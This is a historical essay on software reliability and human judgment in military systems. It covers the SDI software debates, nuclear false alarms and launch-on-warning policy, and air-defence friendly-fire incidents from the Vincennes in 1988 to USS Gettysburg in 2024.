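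Bell Laboratories' own staff cast doubt on the claim that the program worked at once. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990), a US Air Force captain's master's thesis, quotes a letter to Congress from people who designed and maintained the network. They wrote that new equipment, despite rigorous tests, "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network. Shein (1985) offered weaker evidence in another email digest, recalling a friend at Bell whose stories about the 1970s tended to end with the loss of New York City. The letter is stronger evidence because its writers had worked on the network, which the defenders had chosen as their example.

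*SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the comparison between SDI and the telephone network. It listed seven features that give people reason to depend on a system, and Adams reproduces the results. The telephone network had all seven: heavy use and abuse, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences, stable requirements, a well-understood predecessor, a simple design and disciplined development. SDI lacked the first five, and it was too early to judge the other two. Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s, did better than SDI because its requirements were stable and its builders had a predecessor to learn from. But it too had never been heavily used, and its failures would have had serious consequences.

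The telephone network therefore shows that people can build very large programs and make them dependable over time, but it is poor evidence about a program that has to be dependable on its first day.

### How good is good enough?

Buchsbaum also complained that critics were demanding perfection. The defenders increasingly described a more modest goal than Reagan's. The Eastport Study Group thought early deployments would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, though it did not expect them to be nearly perfect. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by 1988 the SDIO was planning three phases, and only the last was meant to eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles. It estimated that the first phase might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

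A defence that lets some warheads through is easy to justify if its owners know roughly how many to expect. Suppose one system reliably stops 80 of every 100 warheads, while another has an 80 per cent chance of stopping them all and a 20 per cent chance of a software failure that stops none. Both stop 80 on average, but a government could plan around only the first. Parnas was worried about the second kind of result. When Brooks asked "How good is good enough?", Parnas answered in a letter to *IEEE Computer* that people first had to know, with high confidence, how good the system was and that it would not fail catastrophically.

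This objection weakens the argument from deterrence less than it weakens the others. Soviet planners could not have tested the American system either, and they might have hesitated to attack even if its software was hopeless. But their hesitation would have come from ignorance, and it would not have given the United States a system it could rely on. John Shore, a computer scientist writing in the same issue of *RISKS* as Moore, pointed out that nobody could establish that SDI worked perfectly even if it did. He therefore thought it absurd to promise that the United States would give up its missiles in return for the defence. McCarthy conceded in that issue that perhaps no one could be sure how good a successful SDI was. He found this reassuring, because an uncertain Soviet Union would have less reason to strike before the system was ready.

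Engineers also replied that no one tests a large system under the worst conceivable conditions, and that they extrapolate from milder tests instead. Henry Spencer made this argument in *Predicting system reliability* (1991). Manufacturers do not fly airliners through the worst turbulence imaginable, and builders do not wait for a once-in-a-century storm before letting people into an office block. Spencer suspected that a demand to test the worst case was often a disguised demand to cancel the project, and noted that no one had ever tested the existing nuclear forces under nuclear attack.

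Spencer was right that "test it fully or don't build it" is an impossible standard. The question, as he said, is how to extrapolate safely, and the answer depends partly on Parnas's distinction between continuous and discrete systems. An engineer who sees a wall bend slightly in a moderate wind learns something about how it will behave in a gale. Spencer's own software example shows how such extrapolation can fail. A computer manufacturer started a large batch of simulations every night, and the sudden load exposed an operating system fault that could occur only within a window of about a hundred nanoseconds. Customers had been using that code widely, with no sign of the fault under lighter loads.

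### The assessment for Congress

In its spending legislation for fiscal year 1986, Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study SDI, including whether anyone could meet its software requirements. Parnas, Seitz and Shore sat on the advisory panel, but the agency alone was responsible for the conclusions. It delivered a classified report in August 1987. After months of argument with the Pentagon, it published an unclassified version in May 1988 that omitted three chapters on how an enemy might defeat or attack the system.

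The Office of Technology Assessment called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because it was hard to test realistically. In passages that Adams quotes, its analysts found no evidence that foreseeable methods would make such software much more dependable, and "no way to ensure" that it would not fail catastrophically when first used. This is close to Parnas's conclusion about confidence. The analysts went further by predicting a significant probability that software would cause a catastrophic failure, a finding the Heritage Foundation reported and disputed. This prediction was harder to support because nobody had a reliable way to calculate the odds.

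The agency did not declare the software impossible to write. Because it had heard from both sides and accepted the critics' point about first use, its judgment has more authority than either side's papers. Charles Zraket, the president of the MITRE Corporation and another member of the advisory panel, thought no one could judge reliability conclusively without much more research and a specific design.

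The Pentagon's advisers also found that the means of testing were not yet ready. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* set out a programme to develop "critically needed" testing capabilities before the decision on full-scale development. Its researchers compared what the system would need with the technology they expected to have, and found deficiencies. They wanted the SDIO to work on ways to assure that the software was correct and to complete the tests within budget and on schedule. These gaps affected the Eastport panel's case, the best of the official replies, because it rested on testing and simulation.

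The defenders' replies were of six types:

1. Testable parts: engineers can divide the system into loosely connected parts, test each one and infer how the whole will perform.
2. Simulation: simulated attacks can largely take the place of a realistic trial.
3. Working precedent: people already depend on systems that are as large and complex, such as the telephone network.
4. Useful though imperfect: a defence that sometimes fails can still save lives or deter an attacker.
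5. Talent and research: no law of computer science forbids the software, so able people with enough time and money will probably produce it.
6. Ordinary extrapolation: engineers never test large systems under the worst conditions, and they safely rely on milder tests.

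## 1979–1990: Launch on warning and human judgment in nuclear decisions

While missile defence was still a proposal, the United States already used computers to watch for a nuclear attack, and these had raised false alarms more than once. The alarms are the period's best evidence on the critics' claim that human judgment must remain part of any decision to use force.

### Three false alarms

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, the screens showed more. Staff called the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, where the sensor data arrived, and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles on their way. Soon a screen at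 the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

The duty controller ordered about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the top duty officers at the three command posts conferred and doubted that the attack was real, because NORAD itself had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

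*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) explained the cause, relying mainly on an investigation by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. A computer at NORAD constantly tested its links to the other command posts by sending filler messages. These had the same form as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. A single chip failed, and random digits began to appear in place of the zero. The designers had left out the standard checks that would have revealed a corrupted message. NORAD kept the same configuration running in the hope that the fault would recur. It recurred three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again.

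An earlier alarm, on 9 November 1979, began with a human mistake. Someone fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was wrongly connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the United States and Canada. Officers discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. The Heritage Foundation later cited a computer's inability to tell a simulated attack from a real one, which had let the test tape trigger this alarm, as an argument for testing SDI by simulation.

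The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system mistook for the glare of missile engines. As with the moonrise of 1960, the sensors had picked up something real that the designers had not allowed for. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and more than three years later Borning could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever failed.

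### The danger of a crisis

Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, began his research in a graduate seminar in 1982. In 1984 he presented an early version of his paper to an international congress of physicians against nuclear war. He thanked Ornstein, Parnas, Jacky and other members of CPSR for their help, so the paper belongs to the same body of criticism and does not independently confirm it.

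Like most people who reviewed the American alarms, he thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Officers had enough time to notice the malfunction, and NORAD's procedures required confirmation from a separate kind of sensor. He was more worried about several things going wrong together during an international crisis than about an isolated computer or operator error, which he did not consider a primary risk of nuclear war compared with other dangers.

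One reason was that each side watched the other. If a failed chip made 100 bomber crews start their engines, the Soviet Union might notice and put its own forces on alert. The Americans might then take the Soviet preparations as confirmation of the original warning. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980, but they would not rule out another false alarm setting off such a sequence.

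The warning system also lacked a realistic trial, though the gap was smaller than for SDI because engineers could watch the system operate every day and correct faults such as the one the moonrise had exposed. But as far as the public knew, it had never operated while both sides were on high alert, and no one had convened the Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of alert, which would bring in the president. Years of peacetime use therefore gave little evidence of how the equipment and the officers would perform in a nuclear crisis.

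Borning argued that, given the possible consequences of a failure, there was considerable doubt about whether anyone could make the system reliable enough. He did not claim to prove that it would fail, and the alarms support his more modest claim well. He acknowledged that replacing old computers and adding error checks would have prevented the failure of June 1980, but these changes would not have helped with events that nobody had anticipated.

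### How many minutes were left

Launch on warning requires every step between detection and launch to finish before the enemy's warheads arrive. The time left for a president can be written as a subtraction:

time to judge = flight time − detection − assessment and conference − transmission of the order and launch

Borning put the flight time of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union at about 30 minutes. Satellites could detect its engine within seconds, computers could process the data within minutes, and warning radars could confirm the missile within 15 minutes of launch. The alerts of 1979 and 1980 lasted about six and three minutes, which gives a rough estimate of the time needed for assessment and a conference. The estimate is probably low, because the officers were cancelling an implausible alarm and did not have to bring in the president.

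The table assumes three minutes for processing satellite data. It leaves out the time needed to transmit the order and launch the missiles, so the real margin would have been smaller in each case.

| Attack | Time available | Detection | Assessment and conference | Left for judgment and launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, confirmed by radar | 30 min | 15 min | 3–6 min | 9–12 min |
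| Land-based missile, satellite data only | 30 min | 3 min | 3–6 min | 21–24 min |
| Pershing II missile fired from Europe at the Soviet Union | 12 min at most | 3 min | 3–6 min | 3–6 min at most |

If transmitting the order and launching took another five minutes, a president who waited for radar would have four to seven minutes to judge. A Soviet leader facing Pershing IIs would have one minute at best. Whether those missiles could reach the command centres around Moscow was disputed, but an American president could face a similar problem. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, wrote that a submarine's missile could destroy Washington with no more than ten minutes' warning.

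Acting on satellite data alone was the easiest way to give a president more time to decide. It could add about 12 minutes, but the president would have to judge the warning without a check from radar, a separate kind of sensor. Radar was one of Petrov's reasons for doubting his satellites.

### The case for launching on warning

Military planners had a serious reason to accept this danger, because missiles were becoming much more accurate. Half the warheads from a newer Minuteman III would reportedly land within 280 metres of the target, compared with 1,300 metres for the older Titan II. Soviet missiles had improved too. An accurate first strike might destroy a country's missiles in their silos, but if the country launched them in time, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos.

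The possibility of such a launch might also discourage an attack. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command testified that the option was useful "because the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used". In May 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the new MX missile would be vulnerable in existing silos only if the United States waited out an attack. They refused to say whether the country was moving towards a policy of not waiting.

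Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, proposed a version of launch on warning with some protection against mistakes. The government would activate it only if American submarines became vulnerable. About 50 missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight. Leaders would decide beforehand how to respond, so during the attack they would only have to judge whether it was real and massive. Garwin calculated that random signals were extraordinarily unlikely to imitate the secret launch code, and that even a thousand such signals a minute would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

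Borning accepted the arithmetic in a narrow sense but thought it misleading, because so many other things could go wrong. A secure code shows that an order came from someone with authority to send it, not that the attack behind the order is real. The proposal also relied on several satellites of one kind, without radar. And the Soviet Union might well fire back at 50 approaching missiles without waiting to learn whether they were armed.

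He saw launch on warning as a symptom of keeping important weapons and command posts at fixed, known locations. Submarines at sea were not vulnerable to more accurate missiles, so a country that relied on them could wait before deciding whether to launch. But the people and equipment needed to command the submarines were still vulnerable, and surviving submarines would not fully solve the problem if an attack might destroy the president's ability to give any order. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that the United States was "operationally geared for launch on warning" because it had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and then retaliate.

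### Ninety seconds

CPSR's 1987 training packet for speakers, which Finn and DuPont quote, described SDI as "an armed early warning system". The description fits the first layer of the defence, which would attack missiles in their boost phase, while their engines were still burning. Borning wrote that this would require action within about 90 seconds of a detected launch.

The officers who cancelled the alert of June 1980 took more than twice as long as that. Even the three minutes assumed above for processing satellite data are twice the length of the boost phase. Faster computers could reduce the processing time, but they could not make people confer much faster. Borning concluded that there was "virtually no possibility of decision making by national leaders".

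Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee raised the issue with officials in April 1984. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said he had not. When Senator Joseph Biden raised the possibility of a mistake by the president, Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, suggested that technology might prevent one. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme. Cooper was treating the president as a possible source of error rather than as the safeguard the senators considered him to be.

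*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on the limits of computers, criticises a common defence of such plans. People concede that no human could do the job, then assume the plan will work because a computer will do it instead. A person would be too slow to meet the 90-second limit, but that is no evidence that a computer would be right.

Borning acknowledged that a mistaken interception would do less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, and might only waste the defence's weapons. But some of the proposed weapons used nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union might mistake submarine-launched interceptors for an attack. Borning was most concerned that a false activation would also put American offensive forces on alert. James Abrahamson, the director of the SDIO, had suggested reducing the risk by placing important parts of the system under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning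 replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for an accidental activation.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, challenged launch on warning in court as unconstitutional, with CPSR's support. His complaint defined a launch-on-warning capability as procedures that could launch retaliatory missiles after an electronic warning but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. In July 1984, a federal district court dismissed the suit because it raised a political question that judges were not competent to decide.

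The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard Johnson's appeal a year later. According to the transcript of *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger*, his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that a launch in peacetime would start a war without the declaration that only Congress can make. She also argued that the president would unlawfully delegate his power as commander-in-chief to a computer and lose his ability to exercise discretion. Brisson told the judges that Congress could cure the first defect by approving the policy, but not the second. She excluded SDI from the case because Johnson objected to retaliatory missiles, not interceptors.

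John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether launch on warning belonged in court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", a notorious ruling in favour of slavery. He argued that the Constitution gave military affairs to the president and Congress, and that Congress would have approved any such capability by funding it. One judge doubted that funding counted as approval. Another suggested that the technology might be a powerful deterrent, and Penrose agreed.

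The judges repeatedly asked whether Johnson was claiming that the capability already existed. Brisson first said he was, then conceded it was not in operation, and finally said he might need to amend the complaint. This uncertainty seems to have hurt Johnson's case. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported in November that the appeals court had upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning. Federal courts may not issue advisory opinions, so the judges did not decide whether such a policy would be constitutional.

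Johnson kept up the campaign. In August 1985 the *RISKS* digest carried his article "Can a Computer Declare War?" (Neumann, 1985), and Borning described a further suit in progress in 1987. The suit alleged that the secretary of defense was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and claimed that the short time available would pass the president's powers to subordinates. That claim was easier to support than the claim that a computer would decide alone. Circuit Judge Beezer wrote an opinion in 1988 on what was probably the same case. No court ever held launch on warning unconstitutional.

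Declassified documents later supported part of Johnson's account. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes such documents, reports that launch on warning and the closely related "launch under attack" became part of the American nuclear war plan during the Carter and Reagan administrations. Secrecy therefore partly explains the lack of public evidence in 1985. However, the inclusion of an option in a war plan does not show that a computer could carry it out without a person, and the procedures Borning described included conferences among people.

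### What the person was supposed to do

The critics expected a human decision-maker to catch the machine's errors, supply context it lacked, and bear responsibility for the result. They often treated these as a single need for human judgment, but each requires something different.

Catching errors requires independent evidence and enough time to consult it. In November 1979, NORAD could check with the sensor sites, and in June 1980, the Strategic Air Command could check with NORAD. Neither check required the president, so people far below the final decision-maker can do this work. Machines can do some of it too, since an ordinary error check would have caught the corrupted messages.

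Context is knowledge about the world that the sensors do not provide, such as Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. But context can also make a false alarm more convincing. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Without the crises in Suez and Hungary, officers would probably have been slower to see a pattern in these reports.

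Johnson based his constitutional claim on responsibility, which, unlike the other two jobs, does not obviously require anyone to act during the attack. Explaining Johnson's theory, one of the appeal judges suggested that the decision to install an automatic launch system would itself be a decision to engage in nuclear combat. A president who made it could be answerable for everything that followed. A decision made years in advance cannot correct a false alarm when it occurs, though it might satisfy someone who mainly wants a person to blame.

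The critics also recognised that people were unreliable. Phillips wrote in *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* (1981) that both the warning computers and human reactions to alerts were unreliable. Borning expected short deadlines to worsen the judgment of officers and leaders, and thought officers in a crisis would be less willing to blame a warning on the computer. He repeated a story about a general in charge of NORAD's combat operations who picked up the special telephone to the Pentagon to demonstrate it and heard nothing, because he hadn't known to dial 0 for the operator.

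Display design could make matters worse. Borning described the growing use of "data fusion", in which computers combine information from many sources into one picture because there is too much for people to merge by hand. The officers in June 1980 had noticed the error partly because their screens showed conflicting information. A fused display might have flagged the conflict or hidden it. During the moonrise alarm of 1960, the system had put the certainty of a Soviet attack at 99.9 per cent. A president with three minutes, one screen and a figure like that would have little basis for disagreeing, and his approval might add nothing to the computer's assessment. Advocates of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons would later face the same difficulty.

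Blair proposed a more demanding remedy than keeping a person in the loop. Under his policy of "no immediate second use", the United States would withhold authority for any offensive operation until 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Leaders would have time to establish what had happened, and no false alarm could lead to an immediate launch. Borning noted that the command system might not survive long enough to transmit the order.

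## 1988–2026: Air-defence shootdowns as tests of the warnings

Nobody built the missile shield that Parnas had warned about, so its software was never used in a real attack. But armed forces have used smaller automated air defences in war, and official inquiries into their worst mistakes show how the software and crews behaved with only minutes to decide. These were easier tests than a nuclear attack would have been, because crews faced only a few aircraft or missiles at a time and engineers could repair the systems between battles. Failures in these easier tests therefore support the critics more strongly than successes count against them.

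### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that the military also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. Its computers recorded the flight second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, whose report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. The table follows the report's timeline, with distances in nautical miles.

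| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, transmitting code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Some men think they hear a report of an Iranian fighter |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at about 6,200 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
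| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser reports an F-14; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | One operator says the aircraft is descending; the captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | More reports of a descent; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and still climbing, as the first missile leaves | Several men later remember an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

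The Aegis data were correct on the important facts, but the crew got two of them wrong. The mistake about the military code began with a device that received aircraft replies from only one distance at a time. The identification supervisor pointed it at the airliner as it left the runway and did not adjust it for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions.

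The supposed descent is harder to explain. The sailor who coordinated air information kept calling out a falling altitude, although his console would have shown it rising. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The captain's adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he told investigators that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen in front of him could not show altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet that the men remembered matched the airliner's altitude half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

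The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. An unidentified aircraft heading from a military airfield towards a ship in battle would have looked threatening even without the F-14 label, and a climbing aircraft could still attack. Crowe was right that Aegis could not have resolved the question, since nobody had ever claimed that it could identify types of aircraft. But Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, because he lacked electronic confirmation, so a correct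 altitude report might well have made him wait again.

The case is strong evidence against assuming that a human in the loop will prevent mistakes. Rogers had to approve the attack, and he relied on information that was less accurate than the computers'. The critics had feared that people would accept a machine's error because they had no time to question it. On the Vincennes, crew members under pressure replaced accurate data with their own error, which fits Borning's expectation that short deadlines would worsen officers' judgment. Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft, but Crist thought Rogers really had less than one minute to decide.

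However, the crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, interpreted the same flight correctly. Some of the sailors thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight. The captain judged it harmless because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. His task was easier because he was considering the danger to his own ship and was not in a gun battle. Still, independent evidence was available to the Vincennes within radio range, as it had been to the officers who cancelled the nuclear alert of June 1980, but its crew didn't use it. Each man who repeated the report that the aircraft was descending seemed to confirm it, but no one was checking it.

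Time headlined its report on the leaked findings *Blaming Men Not Machines*, and the inquiry did find that Aegis had worked as designed. But the design included a listening device that did not follow its target and a main screen that did not show altitude. Fogarty also noted that the Navy's tools for telling friends from enemies were meant mainly for the open ocean, not for a narrow gulf busy with airliners. Smith had described this gap between a specification and the real world. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones would imitate commercial flights.

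The main causes were therefore the interface, training and command, not the code. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat and left an inexperienced one to coordinate the air picture, which Crist believed had removed a check. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, but disciplined no one.

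### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was supposed to protect the area, but it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a timekeeping error in the battery's software.

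Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, a number that binary digits cannot express exactly, just as decimal digits cannot express one third exactly. The computer kept only 24 bits and cut off the rest. GAO gives the accumulated error after 100 hours, 0.3433 seconds, from which the error in each tick follows:

100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 ticks

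0.3433 seconds ÷ 3,600,000 ticks ≈ 0.000000095 seconds per tick

Florida State University's *patriot*, a teaching note, gives the stored value as 0.099999905, which is smaller than 0.1 by the same amount.

After detecting a possible Scud, the radar predicted where it would be next and examined only the range gate, a small region around that point. An error in time shifted the gate away from the missile. GAO found that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width. The widths in the table follow from GAO's figures, which imply a gate about 275 metres across.

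| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the tracking region | Shift as a share of its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

GAO's distances are based on a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere it gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres, still enough to make the radar look in the wrong place.

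The truncation alone would not have caused this. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If the pulses are one second apart and the computer truncates both times in the same way, the errors almost cancel, and the calculated interval is wrong by about a millionth of a second. The Scud moves less than two millimetres in that time.

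Programmers had upset this balance while adapting Patriot to fast missiles. They wrote a more accurate routine for converting clock time but inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places in the program that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. The error in the interval, which had been negligible before the change, reached a third of a second after 100 hours and proved fatal.

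This fits Parnas's account of discrete systems, in which a small change can have a disproportionate effect, and his warning about use outside the conditions designers had assumed. Patriot's designers had expected it to be used against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and its batteries to operate for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, the Army used the batteries against much faster missiles and usually left them in one place.

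On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data that showed the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, but delivery through a war zone took until 26 February, the day after the attack on Dhahran. In the meantime, operators could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The office warned users on 21 February about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because its officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. American commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared causing a shutdown.

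The program was small and simple enough to test for this fault, even without a real enemy. Leaving a battery on for a day and measuring its accuracy would probably have shown it, and the Army did run an endurance test afterwards. Dhahran therefore supports the claim that unexpected conditions expose hidden faults, but not the stronger claim that no practical test could have revealed them. The immediate cause was in the code, but the assumption about running time was a fault in the specification, and the vague warning was a failure of command. A human operator's approval could not have saved the soldiers, because the computer had lost the target it was supposed to engage.

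Some doubt remains about whether a correct clock would have saved them. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

Mark Halpern, an experienced programmer, defended missile defence against Parnas in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (2005). He argued that software is usually among the most dependable parts of a system once people have experience using it. By dependable he meant that it reacts consistently to the same inputs. The Patriot software at Dhahran in 1991 met this standard, because the same running time would have produced the same wrong answer every time.

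Halpern also conceded that revising software makes it as shaky as an unreleased product. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Wartime experience gives engineers good reasons to revise a program, but each revision makes its earlier record weaker evidence of its reliability.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

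Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a human in the loop orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer can launch by itself while operators on the loop only supervise. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, described it as one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, meaning it could apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. The Washington think tank CNAS published his history of the system, *Patriot Wars*, in 2017.

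The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, published a summary of its classified review of Patriot's performance. MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the system. The board thought people should have played a larger part in choosing targets. According to SpaceNews, the summary also said that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that the batteries could not combine their own radar data with information from other sensors.

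Giving operators a larger role would have helped only if they also had better information. If a battery had identified a friendly jet as an enemy missile and asked for permission to fire, an operator with no other source of information might well have agreed. The board knew that the identification problem was old. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the deficiency was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

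Patriot operators' training had made it harder for them to supervise the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for the previous 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". That period began with the Gulf War, when the Army used Patriot, originally designed to defend against aircraft, against Scuds.

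Hawley wrote that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. The operator of a largely automatic battery has little to do while the computer is right, and so gets little practice at noticing when it's wrong. The operator then has to recognise an error within seconds, relying on the same computer's picture of the airspace. A crew can therefore comply with a rule requiring human supervision and still be unable to supervise. The critics of the 1980s recognised how little time people would have, but wrote less about how automation would erode the skills that human judgment requires.

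The board's published criticisms concern identification, training and the decision to run the batteries largely automatically. They do not point to a coding error like the one at Dhahran. The causes were specification, training and command. The specification was at fault because a defence that cannot reliably recognise friendly aircraft is unsuitable for crowded skies, even if it runs its program correctly. The United States had deployed 40 batteries and its allies another 22, which the board thought was more than the threat had justified. The extra batteries gave friendly pilots more to avoid.

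### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The critics expected a system to become more reliable as engineers corrected it in use. Aegis had been through decades of combat deployments and corrections by 22 December 2024, when another American cruiser using it, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 fighter from its own strike group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The downed jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

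The Vincennes's computers had held accurate information about the airliner, whereas the Gettysburg's crew had incomplete information. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that malfunctions, including one in the radar of an early-warning aircraft, made the returning fighters appear on the ship's screens as "unknown". That label was accurate in itself. As in 1988, the crew supplied the more dangerous interpretation, believing the fighters were enemy anti-ship missiles.

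Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigation according to which the ship's identification systems had been breaking down 11 times a day on average. Frequent failures should make a crew more cautious about what the screen shows, but they also leave the crew with less information to correct it. After the incident, the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

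Even so, in the Navy statement that Janes quotes, the investigators pointed mainly to too little training with the carrier strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, rather than to the equipment. The cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of 45 days. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and persist, when they think a superior is making a mistake. On the Vincennes, an officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the warning went no further. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites an account by Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, that the Navy adopted stricter practices for preventing errors on Aegis ships after 1988. The Gettysburg inquiry suggests that such practices, like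 equipment, need constant maintenance.

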